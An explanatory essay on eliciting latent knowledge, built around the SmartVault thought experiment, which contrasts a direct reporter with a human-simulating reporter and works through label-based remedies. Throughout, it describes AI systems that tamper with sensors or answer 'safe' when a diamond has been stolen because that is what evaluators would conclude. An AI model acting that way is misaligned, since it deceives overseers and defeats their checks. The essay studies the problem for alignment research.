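# Eliciting latent knowledge as a choice between hypotheses that fit the same data

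## What does it mean to elicit what a model knows?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that the people training it cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the problem and gave its standard example. The report came from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. The worry is that a system that forecasts the results of a plan may have worked out that the plan ends badly, while everything humans can see of the forecast looks fine. If they could find out what the system has worked out, they could reject the plan.

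### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and many sensors, locks and other devices, and nobody can work out by hand how to operate them all against a skilled thief, so an AI system operates them. The system's core is a learned model, the predictor, which uses the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show if the system carries out those actions. Humans judge how good the predicted outcomes look, and another model learns to imitate their judgements. A search procedure then tries many action sequences and picks one whose forecast this model scores highly.

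This design is attractive because people can judge a plan by its result even when the plan is far too complicated to follow, but the result they judge is an image. One action sequence might keep the thief out, while another lets the thief take the diamond and leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal or a picture in front of the camera. Both forecasts show a diamond, so the humans score them alike and the search doesn't favour the first. This can happen without any part of the system intending to deceive anyone, because the search selects plans by how good their predicted images look.

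Christiano and colleagues think that using many independent sensors, perhaps including cameras that watch each other, is a good idea, but they would rather ask the predictor than rely on them. Sufficiently sophisticated plans may defeat the sensors, and people would have to keep adding equipment to protect the diamond from their own security system. Sending someone to look in person has the same problem, since a plan could also incapacitate the inspector and forge the inspector's report.

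### In what sense the predictor knows

Suppose a plan puts a screen in front of the camera. The footage then depends on the screen and no longer on the room. A predictor that forecasts the footage correctly over many complicated plans of this kind must be computing something that tracks the screen. In this sense it "knows" about the tampering, so there is something to elicit.

A forecast can be right by luck, so good forecasts do not prove that a model knows the fact in question. Christiano and colleagues offer no formal definition of knowledge, but they list informal signs of it. Some feature of the model's computation varies reliably with the fact, and the model forecasts better because of that link. On the particular input, the forecast is also more accurate than the same forecast would have been if the false answer had been true. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues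 (2021) describe belief in a similar way. They expect a good method of ascribing beliefs to an AI system to pick out beliefs that predict its behaviour where it acts competently and that correspond naturally to the computations behind that behaviour. Neither test depends on whether the system is conscious.

Whether a fact is latent depends on whom it is hidden from. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use the term for what is hidden from the person who asks the question. A system may know more than that person because it observes more, as Johann Galle did in 1846 when his telescope showed him Neptune, a planet that other astronomers had only inferred from the orbit of Uranus. Or it may observe the same things and understand them better. Their example is a drone that streams its laser range measurements to a human, who receives every point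 but cannot read the shapes. The SmartVault is like the drone, because the humans can have the footage and the whole action sequence and still miss the theft.

### Attaching a reporter

The predictor is a neural network, which turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate numbers are its activations. One can picture the computation as two stages, one that infers what is happening and one that produces the video. The reporter is an extra output branch that shares the first stage. It uses the predictor's activations to answer questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no while the video shows a diamond, the humans can reject the plan without understanding how the trick works.

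Training a reporter means choosing a loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the desired ones, and then adjusting the network in small steps that lower this number (gradient descent). People supply the desired answers, but they can do so reliably only for easy questions. In the simplest proposal, a weak AI runs the vault during training, so that any tampering is obvious and the humans label only scenes they are sure about. The reporter then has to work on scenes produced by a much stronger AI. Such a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on is called a distribution shift. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system that answers questions about weather reports. In training, the temperatures average 10°C with a standard deviation of 5°C. Later, the reports start to come from hotter countries, where the average is 20°C and the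 standard deviation is 4°C.

Much experimental work uses a probe, a simpler relative of the reporter. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a model's activations. In a typical case, *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) recorded the activations of Gemma 3 language models at every layer, at the last word or word fragment of each response, and fitted a logistic regression to separate honest responses from deceptive ones. Its main score was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case (here, say, a deceptive response) gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Since AUROC measures only ranking, it does not depend on the threshold between the two classes.

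### Two reporters in a simplified case

We can say exactly what a good and a bad reporter would compute only if the predictor is simple enough to describe, so Christiano and colleagues suppose that it predicts using a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram in which each node is a quantity, and arrows run to each node from its parents, the nodes it directly depends on. Each node has a table or formula that gives its probabilities once the values of its parents are known. Together, these tables and formulas fix a probability for every possible combination of values. Inference means setting some nodes to their observed values and working out the probabilities of the rest.

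The predictor's Bayes net has nodes for the first part of the video, the actions and the second part of the video. It also has many other nodes, which may represent anything from the voltage on a wire to the presence of a robber. The predictor sets the nodes for the first part of the video and the actions to their actual values, infers a joint distribution over all the other nodes, and reads its forecast off the node for the second part. If the forecast shows a diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering has to appear somewhere in that distribution.

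The humans who label the data also reason with a Bayes net, but a different one. They see both parts of the video and the action sequence, infer probabilities for their own nodes, and answer each question using the relevant nodes.

A reporter can connect these two nets in more than one way. The direct reporter (the report's "direct translator") converts what the predictor has inferred into values for the human's nodes. Suppose the human net has a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor's net records what occupies each point in space. The direct reporter searches the points for the diamond and sets the human node to match. The human-simulating reporter (the "human simulator") takes only the first part of the video, the actions, and the forecast second part of the video from the predictor. It then runs the human's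 inference on this evidence and reports what the human would conclude.

In symbols, let *z* be everything that the predictor has inferred, *b* the footage before the actions *a*, and *v* the forecast footage. Then, for a question about a human node *h*:

- direct reporter: answer = *f*(*z*), where *f* translates the predictor's nodes into *h*
- human-simulating reporter: answer = *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h* | *b*, *a*, *v*)

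In the second line, the predictor's knowledge of the future affects the answer only through *v*, so the answer cannot use anything the predictor has inferred about the thief that the camera will not show.

In an example with invented numbers, a human sees nothing suspicious in an action sequence and starts with a 10% probability of theft. The human believes the camera would still show a diamond with 1% probability after a theft, and with certainty if there was no theft. When the forecast shows a diamond, the human's probability of theft falls to 0.1 × 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 1), or about 0.1%. If the predictor has inferred that the actions will let a thief in and put up a fake image, the direct reporter answers that the diamond is gone, while the human-simulating reporter answers with 99.9% confidence that it is there.

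Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no general account of what the translating function is or why it must exist, but they give an example in which it is clear and both reporters are short programs. The world is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules about their neighbours. The predictor assigns probabilities to whole histories of the grid. Humans see only the number of live cells in each 1000-by-1000 block, and they explain the changing counts by positing objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally. To estimate the probability that such an object will be at a certain place at a certain time, the direct reporter adds up the probabilities of all histories with the matching pattern of cells there. The human-simulating reporter reduces each history to its block counts, works out what a human would infer from them, and averages those conclusions,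 weighting each by the probability of its history.

A real neural network will not be one tidy Bayes net. The report argues that a messy predictor probably does some of its work in a similar way, and that it would be odd for a sound method to succeed on the messy predictor but fail on the tidy one. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) concerns language models rather than Bayes nets, but still explains the problem by contrasting a direct translator with a human simulator.

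### True answers and honest answers

The direct reporter is honest but not necessarily truthful. Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if whatever it states is true, and honest if it believes whatever it states. An honest system is also truthful if it is "undeluded", meaning that whatever it believes is true. If it is mistaken, it can honestly state falsehoods. *Representation Engineering* (2023) points out that a false answer may show either a lack of capability or dishonesty, and that a test which only checks answers against the facts cannot distinguish between the two.

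Friedl and colleagues make the definitions exact for a question about a variable *Y*. The answer *y* is truthful if *Y* = *y*. It is honest if, given what the system observes, its own model of the world assigns no other value of *Y* a higher probability than *y*. They prove that the two standards coincide for a capable enough system, in suitable environments, when the system can guess *Y* correctly. They assume that the system and the humans describe the world with the same variables, which sets aside ontology mismatch, where the two use different concepts.

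An answer about the vault can be honest or true without being both. Suppose the predictor wrongly infers that the diamond has been stolen. The direct reporter honestly reports a theft, but its answer is false. The human-simulating reporter may say that the diamond is safe, which is true but isn't what the predictor believes.

Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as a standard for AI systems in public use, partly because people can check a statement against the world without first settling what it means for a machine to believe something. Nobody can do that check on hard questions, so elicitation has to aim for honesty there, and it then faces the problem of defining machine belief. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that honesty has no operational definition where researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true.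 The SmartVault example avoids this problem because hardly anyone would dispute what the predictor knows in that case.

### Builder, breaker and the worst case

That choice of clear cases is part of a method in which Christiano and colleagues treat research on the problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. One person can play both roles in turn. The builder proposes a strategy for training a reporter. The breaker describes a possible world in which the strategy might fail, including how the predictor works internally and how humans label the data. The builder then says what a good reporter would do in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder may still object that the scenario is incoherent or argue that training would find the good reporter after all. If the objection fails, the builder abandons the strategy and starts again.

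One plausible counterexample is enough to reject a strategy, however unlikely it may be that real systems resemble it. The standard is this strict because a method that works on systems of roughly human ability might break down soon after they surpass it, with little warning and little time to find another. The aim is therefore a strategy that works however the predictor works internally. The trained system should also need about as much computation as one that answers no questions, and do its original task about as well. Christiano guessed in 2021 that there was perhaps a 50% chance that such a solution exists. A strategy that fails this standard has failed in some conceivable world, but it might still work well on the networks that people actually train.

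The breaker's counterexample counts only if the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. If a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the real one, the diamond has clearly been stolen. But if someone replaces its carbon atoms one by one over many years, it is unclear whether it is still the same diamond, so a reporter that handles this case badly is not a counterexample. The quick swap is enough to defeat the plan of training on easy questions. The predictor forecasts the image of the fake, and the human-simulating reporter answers that the diamond is still on its pedestal, even though it gave the same answers as the direct reporter on every correctly labelled scene in training.

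## Why can two different reporters fit the same training data?

The two reporters fit the training data equally well, and choosing between such hypotheses is an old problem in machine learning. Eliciting latent knowledge can largely be understood as a new case of this problem, but the vault differs from the textbook cases in ways that matter for any remedy.

### Tanks and sunshine

The usual illustration is a story about a neural network that learned to detect enemy tanks hiding in a forest. As Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* tells it, every photograph with tanks came from a sunny day and every photograph without them from a cloudy day, so the network had really learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. (Arbital was a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI alignment.)

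The tank incident probably never happened. In an email reproduced in the LessWrong post *machine learning and unintended consequences*, the computer scientist Ed Fredkin claimed to be the source of the story. He said that about half a century earlier he had heard a talk on a network that could find tanks in a picture, and had remarked from the audience that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one. There are real cases, though. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes one from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had a classifier that told kinds of bugs apart on microscope slides. It was remarkably accurate because the laboratory had made the slides for different bugs on different days, and the size of the bubbles in the slides changed from day to day.

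The labels on the tank photographs might be about tanks or about the weather. A person could notice this and would ask which was meant, but an ordinary classifier settles on one rule without requesting clarification. When two or more reasonable rules fit the training data but give different answers on new cases, the data has inductive ambiguity. The inputs on which the rules differ, such as a photograph of a tank under cloud, are the disputed cases.

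More labels don't help a learner that uses them to refine the wrong rule instead of finding other candidate rules. In Arbital's example, the learner already uses brightness to recognize tanks, and it shows the user patches of random pixels at various light levels to locate the brightness boundary. The user sees no tanks in any of them and answers "not tanks", so the learner's rule becomes that a tank picture has to be very bright.

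Taylor and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned this into a research problem called "inductive ambiguity identification", a name from a 2014 agenda by Soares and Fallenstein. The goal is a system that detects when its training data leave a case open, and asks the user only then. One framework they discuss is KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning. A KWIK learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the labels so far and answers only when they all agree. When they disagree, it outputs a symbol meaning "ambiguous", and a human supplies the label, which eliminates some of the hypotheses. Given a tank under cloud, such a learner would request a label, and that label would eliminate the brightness rule. Under certain conditions, including that the initial set contains a correct hypothesis, the learner makes a limited number of requests and no critical errors.

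### The rules that fit

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give a definition that says exactly which rules tie. Let *F* be the rules that a learning method can choose from, and let *L*(*f*) be the expected loss of a rule *f* on examples from the source of the training data. For a small number ε, the ε-optimal set is

*F*<sup>ε</sup> = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ ε }

The loss here is the share of examples that a rule gets wrong. The error on the training examples estimates this share, but the estimate is too low for a rule that has only memorised them. Trainers therefore hold back some examples and test the rule on those.

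Trainers can use this held-out test to detect memorisers, but not to choose between two rules in the set. Wherever two rules give different answers, at least one is wrong, and each is wrong on at most a share ε of the examples, so they differ on at most 2ε. If ε is 0.001, they differ on average on at most two in every thousand held-out examples, and if ε is zero they differ on none. Collecting more examples from the same source makes the estimate of *L* more exact, but gives the trainers no information about inputs that the source never produces.

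D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many rules that do about equally well on held-out data. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions. They retrained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed that sets a network's starting values. The retrained models did equally well on held-out data, but in every application they behaved differently on stress tests, which use specially designed inputs.

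A model can also fail because its training data favour the wrong rule, which D'Amour and colleagues treat as a separate problem from a tie between rules. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks around lesions that doctors already thought cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the image does not show, so the most accurate rule on those data had to use the ink. Every training run should then fail in the same way, whereas when rules tie, runs that differ only in their random seed can fail differently. Reporters can have both problems, because the two reporters fit correct labels equally well, but the human-simulating reporter fits better when the labels contain human mistakes.

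### The vault in numbers

For example, suppose the trainers have 1,000 easy clips, on which they are sure whether the diamond is safe. A stronger AI then runs the vault and produces 200 hard clips, with action sequences that nobody can follow. The diamond is safe in 120 of them, the camera shows a theft in 40, and in the other 40 the diamond is stolen but the camera doesn't show it. Suppose also that the predictor has correctly inferred what happens in every clip.

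| Clips | Number | Direct reporter | Human-simulating reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,000 | right every time | right every time |
| Hard, diamond safe | 120 | safe | safe |
| Hard, visible theft | 40 | stolen | stolen |
| Hard, hidden theft | 40 | stolen | safe |

On the 200 hard clips, the direct reporter labels 120 safe and the human-simulating reporter labels 160 safe, so they differ on the 40 hidden thefts. Someone who knew the truth would mark the direct reporter right on all 200 and the human-simulating reporter right on 160, or 80%. Over all 1,200 clips, the human-simulating reporter would be right 96.7% of the time, but all 40 of its errors would be thefts reported as safe diamonds.

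The trainers cannot work out these scores. They can label the 40 visible thefts, but the reporters already agree on those. The other 160 hard clips all show a diamond, and the trainers cannot tell which 40 of them are thefts.

### What the comparison explains

The tank comparison shows how a reporter can go wrong even if every label is correct. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* observes that if the trainers make no mistakes, the AI has no reason to prefer the truth to what the questioner thinks is true, so its choice might as well be random.

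Friedl and colleagues describe the same problem in a model that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. All the labels are right, but the model will later have to judge code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. It could have learned to predict whether code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say, and both are optimal in training. Their formal definition of ambiguity covers any pair of objectives. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if, on every training distribution, exactly the same policies (ways of choosing answers) are optimal for both. They base an impossibility theorem on this definition.

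If the reporters give the same answers on the source data, evidence for one over the other has to come from elsewhere, such as labels on disputed cases or the way a reporter computes its answers. Training may also have an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer one rule to another that fits equally well, and the trainers could try to find out which rule it favors. They could train the reporter many times with different seeds. If its answers on the hard clips vary from run to run, the labels don't determine which rule the reporter learns, and training doesn't reliably produce the same one. Consistent answers would be less informative, since a strong bias could produce the same wrong rule in every run.

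Even if nobody could resolve the ambiguity in the vault, noticing it would be useful. Suppose a system keeps both reporters and rejects any plan for which either reports a theft. It rejects all 80 thefts and keeps the 120 safe clips, without any labels on disputed cases. This works only if the direct reporter is among the candidates the system keeps and the others raise few false alarms.

### Where the comparison breaks down

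A KWIK learner can settle the disputed case of a tank under cloud by asking a human to look, but this doesn't work for the hidden thefts. Suppose the learner starts with the two reporters as its hypotheses. It answers on the 160 hard clips where they agree, and asks a human when it reaches a hidden theft. The human sees a diamond and no sign of trouble, and labels the clip safe. The learner then discards the direct reporter, which no longer fits the labels, and keeps the wrong one. A more careful human might decline to answer, but then the learner still can't choose between the two reporters.

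Taylor and colleagues discuss a case much like the vault under a different heading, "generalizable environmental goals". In their example, a system learns to put food in a room. Its training data come from a camera, a scale and people who label the readings or press a button when there is food. The system could instead make an object that has the right weight and looks like a sandwich from where the camera and the human are, and the training data would look the same as if it had provided real food. Like Christiano and colleagues, they would rather not rely on better sensors. They want the system to learn a goal about the room itself and give a low rating to any plan that fools all the sensors at once.

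Brightness matched the tank labels by accident, and a photographer could have broken the match by taking pictures on a cloudy day. But no choice of clips can break the match between the trainers' labels and their beliefs, because the labels record those beliefs. Christiano and colleagues call the human simulator "in some sense the correct way to produce labels". If a human labels a clip from the footage and the actions, a good enough simulation of that human will produce the same label, however unusual the clip is. Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator", since a model can learn to predict any mechanism that checks its answers. If an automatic test suite marked a model's code, the wrong rule would be a model of the test suite.

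Nobody picks the weather to fool the tank detector, but Taylor and colleagues also imagine an enemy who learns about the detector and starts to disguise its tanks. The vault is closer to that case, because its search keeps whatever plans pass. If the reporter simulates humans, the share of disputed cases depends on which plans the search finds, and it could rise far above the 40 in 200 of the example.

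A commenter on the Arbital page questions whether induction is the difficulty. A moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what people would say about two proposed classifications of an unusual picture, the commenter argues, so the difficulty seems to be motivation. Someone pointed out in reply that designers cannot assume such understanding if the system still has to learn by induction what a "user" is and wants. The commenter's doubt is partly justified for the vault, because a predictor good enough to forecast the footage may well represent the fact that its trainers would want to hear about a hidden theft. But we still would not know which rule gradient descent puts into the reporter, since the labels do not determine that.

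The tank story also assumes that the right rule is one of the candidates. A direct reporter exists only if something in the predictor corresponds to the human concept. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that makes long-range forecasts using alien principles of sociology that never refer to what individual people believe or prefer. They think such principles could still be translated into human terms, but they worry most about messier mismatches, in which the predictor's concepts are not recognisable abstractions. Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would be when the question concerns a variable with no counterpart in the system's model of the world. A KWIK learner has no guarantee in that situation.

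### More than two candidates

The direct and human-simulating reporters are two of a very large number that fit the training data. Each of the 40 hidden thefts can get the answer "safe" or "stolen", so there are 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, possible patterns of answers. If *F* is flexible enough, then for every pattern it contains a rule that produces that pattern and is right on all the easy clips. Most of these rules are so arbitrary that no sensible method would learn them, but some are not. For example, a reporter that simulates a more expert human, who would catch 15 of the 40 hidden thefts, calls 145 hard clips safe.

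An idea from logic explains why even a reporter that translates the predictor's own conclusions can give false answers. A sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which fixes what its words refer to. If an interpretation makes every sentence in a set true, logicians call it a model of that set (unrelated to neural network models). This kind of truth, called model-theoretic truth, is easy to achieve because Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", has a model.

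Here, the trainers' answers on the 1,000 easy clips are the sentences, and the predictor's internal states are the things their words might refer to. Training a translating reporter means searching for a dictionary from words to states that makes the answers true. The trainers want "diamond" to refer to whatever the predictor uses to represent diamonds, but the only test of a dictionary is whether it makes the answers true.

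Suppose, for instance, that the predictor represents three separate facts:

- *A*: the real diamond is on the pedestal
- *B*: the thing on camera would pass for the diamond
- *C*: the inner door has stayed shut

In the easy clips, every thief uses the door and every fake is obvious, so *A*, *B* and *C* are all true or all false in each of the 1,000 clips. A reporter can translate "the diamond is safe" as any one of them and make all the trainers' answers true. On the hard clips, *A* gives 120 safe diamonds and *B* gives 160, while the number for *C* depends on how the thieves got in. Each reporter accurately reports the predictor's inference about one variable, but for two of the reporters that variable isn't what the trainers mean by "the diamond is safe".

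More labels would remove many bad dictionaries. One easy clip in which a guard opens the door and leaves the diamond alone would eliminate *C*, and few things in the world are perfectly correlated. A preference for simple dictionaries would remove others. Checking what follows logically from the labelled answers would not help, because an interpretation that makes a set of sentences true also makes all their logical consequences true. But one kind of reporter fits any consistent set of human answers. It works out what the human would say and then constructs an interpretation of the predictor's states that makes this true. A bigger predictor makes more such interpretations possible.

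That last reporter is rather contrived, since constructing an interpretation serves little purpose once it has the answer. It also gives exactly the same answers as the human-simulating reporter on the 200 hard clips, so it adds no new wrong answers. The whole argument also treats the predictor as if it stored neat true-or-false statements, which a real network may not do.

Dictionary *B* is more worrying because it is simple. A reporter that uses it reads the predictor's internal state, so trainers could still end up with this reporter after making sure that theirs was a translator. They would also need a way to tell *A* from *B*, but the two have the same value on every clip that the trainers can label with confidence.

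## Can more or better labels settle the choice?

The usual way to resolve inductive ambiguity is to label a case where the hypotheses disagree, such as a photograph of a tank under cloud for the tank detector. In the vault, the trainers need clips that would fool anyone who only watches them, but whose outcome somebody knows in another way. A correct label on such a clip counts against the human-simulating reporter. Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to get these labels, and for each they describe a reporter that fits all the new labels but still misses some thefts.

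### Labels from the person who planned the theft

In the first strategy, a trusted person operates the vault by hand, tries to trick the people watching, and then labels the clip. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around number 9. An observer who studies the footage and the actions thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. The operator labels the clip "stolen", but a reporter that simulates the observer answers "safe", so the label favours the direct reporter.

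The advantage doesn't last, because the observer would have understood the plan if the operator had explained it. A reporter could simulate a much more patient observer, who checks for all hundred weaknesses before answering. The reporter can't check for everything, but it only has to search as well as it can. For example, an operator could encrypt a message that an equally clever observer would need exponentially long to read. If the predictor correctly forecasts normal-looking footage after the operator's trick, it must have worked out the trick, and Christiano and colleagues argue that the reporter would then find it too. If the predictor missed the trick, the direct reporter also gets the clip wrong. In both cases, the clip no longer gives the direct reporter an advantage.

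The patient observer still fails when a trick depends on something no human knows. For example, the stronger AI might exploit a fact about transistors to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to people. Simulating the operator instead of the observer wouldn't help, because a human operator could have found that sequence of actions only by accident and would be as surprised by the result as anyone else.

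In the example with 200 hard clips, suppose 15 of the 40 hidden thefts use tricks a person could have devised. Labels on staged thefts of this kind would rule out the reporter that calls 160 clips safe, but not the one that calls 145 clips safe, which misses the other 25 thefts.

### Labels from people who know more

If humans don't know enough about transistors, AI systems could help them learn. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" for everything people do to understand the world better, from reading a book to running an experiment, and their second strategy is to automate it. The AI assistants would themselves have to be safe. Proposals for this, such as debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, would train AI systems only on tasks that people can split repeatedly into smaller ones, until a human can check the smallest directly. These proposals have many unsolved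 problems, but Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that they work. A human operator with such assistants could then stage the transistor attack and label it correctly.

The counterexample is that gradient descent, which trained the predictor, may need much less computation to acquire some kinds of knowledge than the human method of considering arguments and running experiments. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts how proteins fold, with a model that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second might take far more computation to train. Since they want a method that needs only a little more computation than training the predictor alone, the assistants may reach that limit before they have taught the humans everything the predictor knows. A reporter could then fit every label by simulating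 the best-informed human possible within the limit, and it would miss any theft that even this human wouldn't understand.

If the assistants bring another 12 of the hidden thefts within reach, the surviving reporter calls 133 clips safe and misses 13 thefts. Nobody knows how many such cases would remain for a real system. Christiano and colleagues claim only that gradient descent could plausibly learn things that people doing science could not. Under their worst-case rules, that plausibility is enough to defeat the strategy, though they leave room for a builder to argue that people doing science could learn whatever gradient descent can.

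### Labels from people who adopt the machine's model

The third strategy tries to close the gap by letting gradient descent improve the humans' own model of the world. It is called imitative generalisation. Let *c* be a change that humans could make to their Bayes net. For each training clip *i*, let *b<sub>i</sub>* be the footage before the actions *a<sub>i</sub>*, and *v<sub>i</sub>* the footage that actually followed. The search looks for the change with the highest score, roughly

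score(*c*) = log *P*<sub>human</sub>(*c*) + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log *P*<sub>human</sub>(*v<sub>i</sub>* | *b<sub>i</sub>*, *a<sub>i</sub>*, *c*)

The first term measures how plausible the change seems to humans beforehand. The second measures how well they would predict the footage after adopting it. Humans can't try every change, so a model learns to predict how well a human with AI assistants would do after each one. The humans then adopt the change that scores best, operate the vault with their improved understanding, and label the results. If this works, they understand what the predictor has learned and can recognize the remaining 13 thefts too.

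The second term rewards only good predictions of footage. The trainers hope that the winning change will add facts about transistors and leave the nodes for diamonds and robbers unchanged, but the net that predicts best may have no node for a diamond. The humans could then predict the video very well without knowing how to say whether the diamond is in the room. Or the winning change might keep the node but alter what it refers to, which Christiano and colleagues consider just as bad, or worse if the humans don't notice.

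This is ontology mismatch, in which the model and the humans use different concepts. In a simple case, humans describe the world as solid objects and fluids while the AI represents it as atoms. Christiano and colleagues find such examples useful but don't expect this kind of mismatch in practice. They worry most about messier mismatches, and their example is the large language models of 2021, in which researchers could recognise some structures but not many others. They thought these models might mostly use human concepts that nobody had located yet, or that some of the models' thinking might be quite alien.

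Having the predictor's net might still help a lot. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens who simulate our universe give us the program. Discovering its rules unaided might have taken humanity tens of thousands of years, but people who could compare the running code with the rendered video might match its parts to familiar things in a few years. The right match might be obvious once somebody found it. The researchers aren't satisfied with this, because they want to describe how people would recognise the right match for any net they might receive. Without such a description, people still have only a net that predicts well, some labelled clips, and at least two ways of reading answers out of the net that fit those clips.

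The 2021 report "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls the task of finding the right match "ontology identification", and leaves open whether it made up 5% or 50% of what remained to be solved. The other main difficulty expected was a predictor that runs its own learning or planning, so that some of the knowledge sits in a second model within the first.

### What wrong labels do

All three strategies assume the labels are correct. Suppose the trainers mislabel 10 of the 1,000 easy clips. In these 10, the thief leaves a glass copy that is slightly too small, and the trainers confidently write "safe". A good model of the trainers predicts this mistake from the footage.

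| Easy clips | Number | Label | Direct reporter | Human-simulating reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled | 990 | true | matches | matches |
| Small glass copy | 10 | "safe" | "stolen" | "safe" |
| Apparent accuracy | 1,000 | | 99% | 100% |

The reporters no longer tie, because the human-simulating one fits the labels better. Held-out clips give the same result if the same people label them, since those labels contain the same kind of mistake. Collecting more clips labeled by these trainers only strengthens the evidence that appears to favor the wrong reporter.

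Random mistakes do less harm. If the trainers had pressed the wrong key on ten random clips, neither reporter could have predicted which ones, and both would have scored 99%. Friedl and colleagues similarly distinguish noisy mistakes, which nobody can predict, from learnable ones, which a system can model and exploit.

We can calculate how strongly a learner would have to favour the direct reporter to outweigh the ten glass copies. Suppose an idealised learner treats each label as having a 1% chance of being a random slip. The labels have probability 0.99<sup>1000</sup> if the human-simulating reporter is the true rule, and 0.99<sup>990</sup> × 0.01<sup>10</sup> if the direct reporter is. The ratio is 99<sup>10</sup>, or about 9 × 10<sup>19</sup>, so the learner would have to start out considering the direct reporter that many times more probable. With one predictable mistake instead of ten,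 the factor would be only 99. Gradient descent doesn't work this way, but the calculation illustrates what Christiano and colleagues mean by a margin of error. A method with some built-in preference for the direct reporter would tolerate a few wrong labels, and a stronger preference would tolerate more.

They suggest several ways to stay inside that margin. The trainers could penalise an answer only when they are confident that it is worse than some alternative, and let doubtful answers pass. A second AI could point out how a label might be wrong ("the stone looks small"), so that the trainers withhold it. The trainers could also find the few labels that most influence how the reporter answers disputed cases, and recheck or discard those. This last method would matter most in a very large data set. With a billion clips, even an error rate of one in a billion leaves a wrong label in the set,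 and nobody can check every clip with extreme care.

Once the trainers have corrected the ten labels, both reporters score 100% again, so the labels still don't favor either one. This is one reason Christiano and colleagues treat label errors as the lesser problem. They note that others have called such errors the core obstacle, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects them to cause trouble for sufficiently powerful AI.

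Another remedy leaves the wrong labels in place and tells the model how far to trust them. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, each training example carries a note describing its evaluator. After training, the developers attach a note describing a better evaluator than any in the data. In one experiment, a small language model saw a one-digit sum with a user's answer and had to judge whether the answer was right. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and *s* points for accepting one. The value of *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and stood for how easily the evaluator could be swayed. Models trained without notes accepted 47.9% of wrong answers. Models trained with notes, and then given one describing an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all, accepted 21.6% on average over nine training runs. Six of the nine learned to use the notes well, and three remained about as likely to agree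 with the user as the original model.

Whenever *s* was below 1, this experiment rewarded rejecting a wrong answer more than accepting it, so part of the feedback favoured the truth on exactly the disputed cases. That made it easier than the vault, where the trainers have no such feedback for the hidden thefts.

A second experiment comes closer, because all the training articles had a political slant and the note "UNBIASED" appeared only after training. An automated grader rated 64.8% of the resulting answers even-handed, against 49.8% after training without notes. But the original model scored 82.0% before this training. The note recovered part of an ability that the slanted articles had damaged, so the experiment doesn't show that a note can bring out knowledge that nobody could check.

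### The weather reporter

Friedl and colleagues turn these arguments about labels into theorems using causal influence diagrams. A causal influence diagram is a Bayes net, whose ordinary "chance" nodes describe the world, with added decision nodes, where an agent chooses something, and utility nodes, which give the reward the agent is trained to maximise. An arrow from one node into a decision node means that the agent knows the first node's value when it chooses.

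The diagram for their weather-report system has these nodes:

- *M*<sub>1</sub>, *M*<sub>2</sub>, *M*<sub>3</sub> (chance): the reported temperature, rainfall and wind speed
- *Y* (chance): whether the sun was shining, which no instrument recorded
- *Q* (chance): the question
- *D* (decision): the system's answer
- *U* (utility): the reward for the answer

Arrows run from *Y* to the measurements because sunshine affects them. Arrows also run from the measurements and the question to *D*. The variables with arrows into *D* are observable to the system, and all others are latent for it. The system can still guess sunshine from the temperature and the rain. The developers see the same reports, so *Y* is latent for them too. They can check an answer about temperature against the report, but not an answer about sunshine. The diagram therefore has no arrow from *Y* to *U*.

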